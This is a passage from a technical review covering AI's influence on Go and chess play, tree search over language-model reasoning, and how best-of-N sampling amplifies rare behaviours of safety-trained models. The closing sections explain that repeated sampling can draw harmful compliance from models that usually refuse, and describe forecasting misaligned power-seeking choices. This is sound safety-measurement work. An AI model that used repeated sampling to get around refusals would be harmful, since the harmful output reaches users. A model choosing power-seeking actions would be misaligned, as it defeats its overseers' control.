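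Players also became more alike. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then rose to 37%. A standard index of concentration increased from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. Novelty can still increase at the same time, because players who use the same corner patterns can combine them into whole-board positions that nobody has tried.

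*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a much smaller effect in 118,348 games going back to 1600. The programs disturbed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. Beheim focuses on the first two moves, which mostly claim empty corners, whereas Choi and colleagues follow play inside a corner. The programs seem to have changed how people fight over corners much more than where they start.

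Beheim also gives an example from before players had such programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. The move soon vanished from professional play, despite its respectable win rate. Players were already dropping moves on a stronger player's authority, and they now largely defer to the programs instead.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

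Players usually consult a program about one position at a time. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract more general ideas from the chess version of AlphaZero and teach them to people.

They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with lines that it had rejected. Each position along a line produces a set of activations, z, inside the network. The researchers looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries that satisfied

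v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Such a vector may represent an idea that the preferred plan uses and the others lack. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

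The method produces many vectors that are useless or represent familiar ideas. The researchers kept a vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked the idea and could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for those vectors better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

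| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose without this weakness.

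Results improved for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. If each idea is one observation, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less certain than reported, though still more than two standard errors above zero. The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

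A puzzle counted as solved when the player found AlphaZero's choice. The scores therefore show that the grandmasters came to choose moves more like AlphaZero's, but checking whether each of those moves was better would require a different strong engine.

### Studying with KataGo

By 2026, professionals trained daily with programs such as KataGo and copied their moves instead of developing their own style, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. By comparison, about 40% of professional moves since 1950 match KataGo's choice in Shin and colleagues' data, which cover only the first 60 moves of each game. Lee Sedol, now retired, says "Go has become a mind sport" in Michelle Kim's February report for MIT Technology Review, as quoted by a reader in smatovic's forum thread *Article*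 (2026).

세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* (2026) reports that Korean professionals have practically discarded the old joseki, but that people still don't understand exactly why the programs play many of their moves. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's professional Go organisation, says in the article that players often leave a program's sequence because they cannot follow it all the way, and that fights in the centre frequently start at that point.

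Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young players, worries in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* (2026) that pupils who get answers so easily will lose the ability to think for themselves. He wants them to understand why a program plays a move rather than memorise it. In the terms used for AlphaGo, a player who only memorises has copied part of the program's policy without its value estimates. That player has no guidance once the opponent plays a move outside the memorised sequence.

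Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals were only memorising the program's moves. Move quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game no longer matches any earlier one, and in replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice. The first result is weaker evidence than the other two that players learned something they could apply in new positions, because a player who had memorised the program's second-best move would count as differing from its choice. Choi and colleagues found larger changes among the top tenth of professionals than among the bottom tenth, and suggest that strong players can work out the reasons for the programs' moves, which are not included in the programs' output.

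### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points, and The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start of the third game. Such an estimate assumes much stronger play than a human can sustain, and he had lost the first game with the same handicap. Before the match, many experts thought even one win would be a success.

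KataGo opened the second game with one of the long joseki that programs have introduced since 2016. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board. He had studied KataGo for months, though he may have worked out some of the moves during the game. Knowing the sequence left the program fewer chances to catch up. At move 102 he split a large white group, although KataGo calculated that a fight would lower his chances. He won by 4.5 points and took the third game by 11.5.

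Afterwards, he said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. AlphaGo had played bad moves when it fell behind against Lee Sedol. The difference may be partly because KataGo gets credit for the final margin, so better moves still earn it more in a lost game.

The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been too few. We can't confirm this from the match, because no professional from before 2016 played KataGo at that handicap. Shin Jin-seo would not say he could consistently win with two stones.

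### Whose prior, and when

A move is improbable only relative to a particular policy at a particular time. AlphaGo's prior for move 37 reflected how people played on an online server before 2016. A network trained on professional games from 2021 would assign high probabilities to corner patterns that the earlier network had rarely seen. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, describes the reverse in chess, where young grandmasters deliberately choose moves that engines rate slightly lower because their opponents have prepared for the engines' favourites. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won with a reply that one commentator had not seen in 25 years. Engines had long rated it inferior, which is partly why it surprised an opponent who had trained with them.

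The starting policy seems to matter less the longer training goes on. AlphaGo Master, a program from early 2017, used AlphaGo Zero's training algorithm but started with a network trained on human games. It reached an Elo rating of 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Both were much stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. Master also had handcrafted features and rollouts, so the gap between it and Zero can't be attributed to the starting policy alone, and the ratings don't show whether the two chose similar moves.

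Human games give some evidence about the moves themselves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of matches, in which human moves increasingly agreed with those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when people could copy such programs, but copying can't explain the earlier convergence. People and self-play programs started from very different habits, but the same rules decided their games, and over many games those rules influenced their play more than the habits did.

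This applies only where one move wins more often than another. If two moves win equally often, the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to their priors, so training the policy on those visits does little to change it. A preference in the starting policy can then persist through any number of training rounds.

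## Tree search over language-model reasoning steps

Researchers have adapted AlphaZero's search to language models, so that a program can compare several ways of continuing an argument before choosing one. The policy, which proposes the steps, has more influence here than in Go because no rules list the possible next steps, so the search can consider only those that the language model writes.

### From board positions to partial answers

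In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) match each part of the Go system to a part of a language system.

| Part of the search | Go | Language-model reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position on the board | The question and the text written so far |
| Action | A legal move | The next sentence, step or token |
| Result of an action | The new position | The old text with the new piece added |
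| Proposer | Policy network | The language model |
| Evaluator | Value network | A value network, reward model or checker |

The value network is often the language model itself with a small extra output that gives a number instead of a word. Because there is no opponent, the search backs up this number without switching its sign at each level.

The rules of Go define a move, but the designer of a language search has to decide where each step ends. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, end a step at each line break. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses steps of 256 tokens, which allows about 64 steps in an answer of 16,384 tokens. In its tests of lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, start a new step where the model becomes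 markedly less certain of its next words. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) calls choosing where to branch a key challenge, because that choice determines which lines of reasoning the search explores.

The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, but a program searching over reasoning steps often has no correct answer to check its finished answers against. Feng and colleagues train a reward model to score complete answers. When Zhang and colleagues search at test time, they give a finished answer +1 if it agrees with the most common answer in the tree so far, and −1 if it doesn't. The language model therefore generates the candidates and, through its majority answer, also provides the standard for scoring them.

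### One expansion

Suppose the search of Ugadiarov and colleagues reaches a partial solution that it has not yet expanded, and the number of candidates per node, w, is four. The language model writes four different next sentences, with probabilities of 2%, 1%, 0.6% and 0.4%. The program divides each probability by their total, 4%, to get priors of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The search does not use the other 96% of the probability, which belonged to sentences the model did not write this time.

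The value network then scores each of the four longer texts by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. The program also backs up the value of the newly expanded text along the path to the root.

When the simulations run out, the program adds one step to its answer and begins a new search from there, so it can't undo that step later. Feng and colleagues also describe a variant that starts every pass from the original question, which uses more tokens but means the search can change its first steps.

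Rescaling the priors to sum to 1 raises the prior of an improbable step once the model has generated it. If a step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is generated alongside others whose probabilities total 4%, its prior becomes about 0.25%, 25 times its original probability.

### What the tree leaves out

In Go, even a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 is in the tree from the start. If a language search draws 24 samples at a node, a step that improbable has only about a 0.24% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁴) of being among them. If it isn't drawn, further simulations won't add it, because the node keeps the candidates from its first expansion. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the steps in the tree and those the model could write.

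Searching token by token would close the gap in principle, since a program can list a model's whole vocabulary, but it also makes the tree much deeper. In practice, Feng and colleagues kept at most 50 tokens at each point and stopped at a depth of 64. Their sentence-level trees for school mathematics were at most 8 steps deep.

Other searches let the list of candidates grow. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe a search for proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a mathematical proof. The program may ask the model for new steps at a node as long as the number of requests M satisfies

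M ≤ C · N^α

where N is the node's visit count, and C and α are constants that the designer chooses. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, a node with 10,000 visits has made 100 requests. If each request produced one step, the 1-in-10,000 step would have about a 1% chance of being among them.

These figures apply to a step however it is worded. The probability of one exact sentence is a poor guide to how unusual its content is. If a model gives each of 20 successive tokens a probability of 60%, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 27,000, even if it says something obvious that the model would nearly always say in some form.

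### ReSCALE and the cost of a longer search

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested AlphaZero-style search at three budgets with Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023. The larger budgets used wider and deeper trees and more simulations. The tasks were GSM8K, which consists of school math word problems, and Game24, in which the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to each task. For the value network, they sampled solutions from three saved versions of the model, kept 51 different ones per problem, and trained the network to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be correct.

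The table also shows ReSCALE, their modified search, which uses the same language model and value network.

| Task | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

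On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search lost 3.1 points between the middle budget and the largest. That left it level with best-of-32 sampling scored by the same value network, which reached 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. The 1.4-point drop on Game24 is much weaker evidence, since it amounts to about four problems if Ugadiarov and colleagues used the same test set of roughly 300 problems as Feng and colleagues. Search clearly helped on that task, where best-of-32 solved only 54.1%.

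To find the cause, Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees for problems the search got wrong. Visits were concentrated on a few steps while others went almost unexamined, and the imbalance grew with the budget. Because the program tends to choose the most visited step at the root, it passed over alternatives that might have been better.

This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. PUCT is designed to concentrate its visits on the steps with the highest average values, so a successful search also produces a lopsided tree. Comparing these trees with those of correctly solved problems would show whether the imbalance occurs only in failures. The value network may also contribute to the failures, because a longer PUCT search gives its estimates, including the wrong ones, more weight relative to the prior.

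ReSCALE replaces PUCT at the root with Gumbel selection and sequential halving. The last two candidates get equal numbers of simulations, even if one looked better early on. ReSCALE also changes the selection rule below the root. It always takes the winning step, whereas the AlphaZero-style version samples a step with probabilities that depend on the visit counts.

With these changes, accuracy no longer falls at the largest budget. Ugadiarov and colleagues also say that it rises steadily, but this is less certain. On GSM8K, accuracy rises by half a point from the middle budget to the largest, while settings at the same budget differ by about one point. The best single setting's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 59.7%. At the smallest budget, ReSCALE did slightly worse than the original search on both tasks.

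In an ablation on GSM8K, with 50 simulations and up to 24 candidates per node, the full method scored 60.1%. Restoring PUCT at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the random Gumbel numbers lowered it by 1.7. Sequential halving therefore accounts for most of the benefit, although the ablation didn't separately test the new rule below the root or the switch to a fixed final choice.

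At the largest budget on GSM8K, the same proposer and evaluator scored 53.6% under one rule and 58.4% under the other. This difference comes from how the program allocates its search effort and chooses its final answer, so an experiment that swaps only the proposer and evaluator would not detect it.

### Branches that repeat each other

A tree search can sample many continuations of a partial solution and get far fewer distinct ideas. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, using Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and a beam search that drew 20 continuations from each partial solution. They converted the continuations into vectors and found that most pairs from the same partial solution had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

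Two solutions to the same word problem share most of their numbers and nouns, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that they reason alike. But more similar continuations also reached fewer different final answers, with an average rank correlation of about −0.5, which is better evidence of redundancy.

Huang and colleagues use this to save computation. When the candidate steps at a node resemble one another, their program keeps only the best few and draws fewer continuations from each. In the most favourable case, MCTS with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on a set of competition problems, token use fell by about 90%, from about 134,000 per problem to 14,000, while accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the same method saved only 31% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%.

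Repeated reasoning steps can also distort how the search divides its visits among branches. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a real search tree in which two branches solve an algebra problem by the same substitution, worded differently, and a third uses another identity. The search has visited the first branch eight times and the other two once each. The exploration bonus is based on visit counts, so the reworded branch receives the same bonus as the new idea.

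Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simple choice problem, if every inferior idea appears in m wordings, a search that counts visits to each wording separately eventually wastes m times as much effort as one that shares counts across wordings. Their proof is for UCT, an older selection rule whose bonus doesn't depend on the prior. The problem should be milder under PUCT, because ten wordings of one idea split its prior and so together receive about as many visits as a single branch would.

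Their remedy replaces the visit count with an estimate of how familiar a step is. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of a step as input and learns to predict a list of random +1s and −1s, with a new list drawn each time the step comes up. The network can memorise the list for a step that has come up once, but after 16 occurrences the best prediction is the average of 16 lists, whose squared entries average only 1/16. Small outputs therefore indicate familiar steps, and a reworded version of a familiar step should also produce small outputs if its representation is similar.

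On five sets of competition problems, using this estimate instead of ordinary MCTS in both training and testing raised average accuracy from 27.8% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the counts at test time, the gains were 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Shared counting is a less clear explanation for the gains at test time. Zhang and colleagues freeze the small network after training, so its estimates don't rise when a search revisits a branch, and the gains can't come from counting the current search's visits better. They more likely come from a fixed preference for steps that were rare in training. The sharing between related branches is also weak. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated counts of branches with the same reasoning rose by only 5.5%, while those of branches with different reasoning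 fell by 3.2%.

Formal proof offers a more exact solution. Lean can show exactly which goals remain after each step, so Wang and colleagues' program merges two candidates that leave the same goals and adds their priors. Ordinary prose has no such test for whether two steps are equivalent.

### Tree search in 2026

Researchers still actively study explicit tree search, but the best-known reasoning models were built another way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers had the model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over those steps with a value model, and trained both models on the results, as in AlphaGo Zero.

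DeepSeek had to limit how far each node could expand because there were so many possible texts, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also had difficulty training a value model to judge single steps. The report adds that such judgements are hard in long reasoning because the model may later correct what it wrote, so an early error is weaker evidence about the final answer. DeepSeek concluded that search can help at test time if a good value model already exists, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained a significant challenge.

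R1 instead writes one long chain of reasoning, in which it can check its work, backtrack and try something else. DeepSeek trained it without a value model, by sampling groups of complete answers and reinforcing those that scored above their group's average. On a set of problems from 2024 competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. The language model does both the proposing and the judging, so there is no separate evaluator to swap when the model is in use.

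Extra samples still help when a model reasons in long chains. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with one answer each and 86.7% by majority vote, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90% of the problems. The DeepSeek report suggests that tree search could also complement long chains.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the training methods that followed. It reports that methods without a value model dominate and that tree search inside reinforcement learning is still a largely open area. Zhang and colleagues' results may explain why few developers have switched. Training with ordinary MCTS instead of a standard method that samples whole answers raised accuracy only from 21.6% to 22.3% for one model and from 52.0% to 53.3% for the other, when the trained models answered without search.

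Search is better established for producing training data and for tasks where a program can check the result. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that developers use it to find good reasoning traces and then fine-tune models on them. They also cover searches over code, where the search can run tests, and over the actions of agents in interactive environments. In one method for agents, the language model predicts each action's result, so the search can compare actions before the agent takes any. Their survey describes published methods, so it can't show how often companies use tree search in commercial products.

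These searches are small by the standards of Go. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 simulations as typical for mathematics, compared with 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training. In the formula of Grill and colleagues, the weight λ on staying near the prior is about 0.12 for 50 simulations over 24 candidates, and about 0.03 for 1,600 simulations over 250 Go moves (with c = 1.25 in both). The language model's prior therefore counts about four times as much, relative to a given difference in value, as the prior in Go. The language model also generates the candidates.

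Formal proof is closer to Go, because Lean checks the finished proof. Wang and colleagues ran up to 8,192 simulations per attempt with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and solved 79.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test, within 32 attempts. A model of the same size that writes whole proofs without a tree solved 76.6% in 32 attempts. The search also used a separate 8-billion-parameter model to look up relevant theorems, and the two systems didn't use equal computation. Some larger models that write whole proofs did better than both, including a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 86.1%.

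Even with a proof checker, an incomplete proof can pass as complete. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited proofs that Lean had compiled and found that some depended on a built-in placeholder for a missing proof. A text scan for the placeholder's usual name had missed them. They don't attribute these false proofs to the search.

As training progressed, Wang and colleagues' model completed proofs in fewer, larger steps. It increasingly introduced useful intermediate claims and combined several operations in a single step. The tree search treats such a step as one candidate, so it can accept or reject the whole step but can't choose among the decisions inside it.

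## Best-of-N sampling and rare behaviours of safety-trained models

Best-of-N sampling, in which the system returns the highest-scoring of N complete answers, is the simplest kind of search. It is one level deep, with no tree and no bonus for neglected branches. Its behaviour depends only on the proposer, the evaluator and N, so one can easily calculate how far the search can raise the rate of a behaviour that a safety-trained model almost never shows.

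### The chance that a rare behaviour appears

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour in a fraction p of its answers to some prompt. As with the cautious proposer's shortcut, the behaviour appears among N independent answers unless all of them avoid it, so its chance of appearing is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N·p

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

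If p is 1 in 100,000 and N is 1,000, then N·p is 1% and the exact chance is 0.995%, so about one batch in a hundred contains the behaviour. When N·p is no longer small, it noticeably overestimates the chance. With 100,000 samples, N·p is 100% but the true chance is 63%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a version of the same calculation, in which an answer with a probability of at least 3/N has a more than 95% chance of appearing in N samples. Reaching that chance for this behaviour takes 300,000 samples.

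The probability that the system returns a behaviour is also at most N·p, whatever evaluator it uses, because it can't return a behaviour that none of the samples contains. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the general result that best-of-N multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N.

### From appearing to being returned

As in the shortcut example, the evaluator determines how often the system returns the behaviour. If the evaluator scores the behaviour above everything else, the rate is about 1%, nearly 1,000 times the model's own rate. If the scores are unrelated to the behaviour, the rate stays at p. If the evaluator scores the behaviour below everything else, the rate falls to 10^−5,000.

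*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that also covers the cases in between. Let F be the probability that a random answer from the model scores no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the probability that it scores lower. Best-of-N returns the given answer with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. The table applies this formula to the behaviour with p = 0.001%, assuming every answer showing that behaviour gets the same score.

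| Evaluator's ranking of the behaviour | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above all other answers | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Above all but the top 0.1% of answers | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.37% | about 0% |
| Unrelated to the score | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Below all other answers | 0.001% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

In the second row, the rate first rises because more samples make the behaviour more likely to appear, then falls because more samples also produce the few answers that score higher. With a thousand samples, best-of-N makes the behaviour more common only if the evaluator ranks it in the top 0.7% of the model's answers. An evaluator that mildly favours a behaviour, ranking it above 90% of the alternatives, would practically eliminate it. The dangerous behaviours are those the evaluator ranks at the very top, whether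 by design or by mistake.

The cap of N·p also holds only if the number of samples, N, is fixed. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold. If only answers with the unwanted behaviour pass, and p is 1 in 100,000, the system always returns one of them, after 100,000 samples on average.

### How far best-of-N moves the model as a whole

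Researchers often summarise the effect of best-of-N with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Grill and colleagues used to measure how far a search departs from its prior. Here it is the logarithm of how many times more probable the search has made an answer, averaged over the answers the system returns. For best-of-N, it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the bound for a thousand samples is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats. Since e^5.9 is about 370, the search makes the answers it returns at most about 370 times more probable, on a geometric average. The bound grows slowly with the number of samples, reaching only 12.8 nats at a million.

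Many papers had used this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and can be far too high. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^N. This at most doubles that answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very improbable, as is usually the case for long texts. If no answer has a probability above 1 in 100 million, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 0.02 nats for a thousand samples.

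Beirami and colleagues suggest that the bound could help a company guarantee that its system doesn't drift too far from a safe model. This guarantee is weak for rare behaviours because the divergence is an average over all answers. Suppose the evaluator ranks the behaviour from the example highest and scores everything else equally. Best-of-1,000 then makes the behaviour nearly 1,000 times more common, but the divergence is only about 0.06 nats.

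A divergence limit of 5.9 nats alone would allow a system to show the behaviour in 57% of its answers, whereas the N·p bound limits best-of-1,000 to 1%. A developer worried about one particular behaviour therefore learns much more from the N·p bound.

### Repeated attempts across many prompts

How often a model shows a behaviour varies from prompt to prompt, and this changes how the average success rate grows with the number of attempts, N. On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with N. But across sets of prompts, researchers found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power law, in proportion to N^−b for some constant b.

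*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the discrepancy. Some prompts have such low success rates that they still fail after a very large number of attempts, and these prompts eventually account for nearly all the remaining failures. If every prompt has a success rate of 50%, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is about 10^−30. If the success rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their average is still 50%, but the average chance that all 100 attempts fail is 1/101, or about 1%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many attempts.

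Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the power law appears exactly when the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They checked this explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 requests that models should refuse. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the requests. None of them had a tiny success rate for that model, so its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

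A model's average rate on single attempts is a poor predictor of its behaviour in a large search. Suppose model A shows an unwanted behaviour in 0.1% of its answers to every prompt, while model B shows it in half of its answers to 1% of prompts and never on the rest. On single attempts, A looks safer, with an average rate of 0.1% against 0.5%. After 10,000 attempts per prompt, A has shown the behaviour on almost every prompt, but B has shown it on only 1% of them.

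*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety ranking of two models changed after 1,000 samples per prompt. A developer choosing a proposer should therefore compare the safety of candidate models at the number of samples the search will use.

### Forecasting the worst behaviour in deployment

A widely used model produces a very large sample of answers even without best-of-N, and every answer reaches someone. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. This model would give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

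Tests before release are much smaller. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n samples almost always contain no example of a behaviour much rarer than 1 in n, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. If a thousand samples contain no example, they rule out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Plain sampling becomes infeasible at probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

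In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows a rare behaviour. Most of the risk in deployment comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain some with higher probabilities than any in the test.

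The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. If that probability is about 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−6 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.4, about 1 in 2,400, for 100,000.

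Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also gave a model many system prompts (standing instructions that set its role) and asked it multiple-choice questions. They then forecast how many of the prompts would lead it to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

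| Quantity forecast | Line through highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that led to misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

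When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% fell within that range. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

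Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other wordings with the same content. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful harmful content. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

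The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew on the same kinds of queries. Forecasting has proved harder with real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

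According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecast works only if the highest scores continue along a straight line and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will contain no dangerous prompts 99% of the time, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may carry no information about the dangerous ones.

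This may explain why Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates. A language model wrote their queries from set instructions, so they were probably more uniform than real users' queries.

A different approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the prompts with the most extreme responses, sample new prompts near them, keep the most extreme of those, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, five stages reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. They used as few as 200 responses to estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers. Because the prompts are artificial, the results allow a fair comparison of models but don't predict rates in actual use.

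To predict more common behaviours, a developer can run a new model on realistic conversations before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, in comparable cases where a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

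### Removed or made rare

Angell and colleagues found that safety-trained open models that almost always refuse a disallowed request on one attempt often comply at least once over a very large number of attempts. Training made compliance with those requests rare but did not eliminate it. If training cuts a behaviour's rate from 1% to 1 in 100,000, a search that draws 1,000 samples can still output the behaviour almost 1% of the time, provided its evaluator scores that behaviour highest.

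But a rate above zero is weak evidence of a remaining disposition, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. Even a model that had never learned the behaviour would produce it once in an astronomical number of samples. A more informative measurement would compare the rate after safety training with the rate before it, and with the rate of equally long answers that the model has no particular tendency to give.

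It would also have to cover many wordings of each request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. Manley and Wasserman define a disposition as a rate over situations of a given kind. By that standard, safety training had weakened the disposition to answer harmfully much more under some wordings than others.

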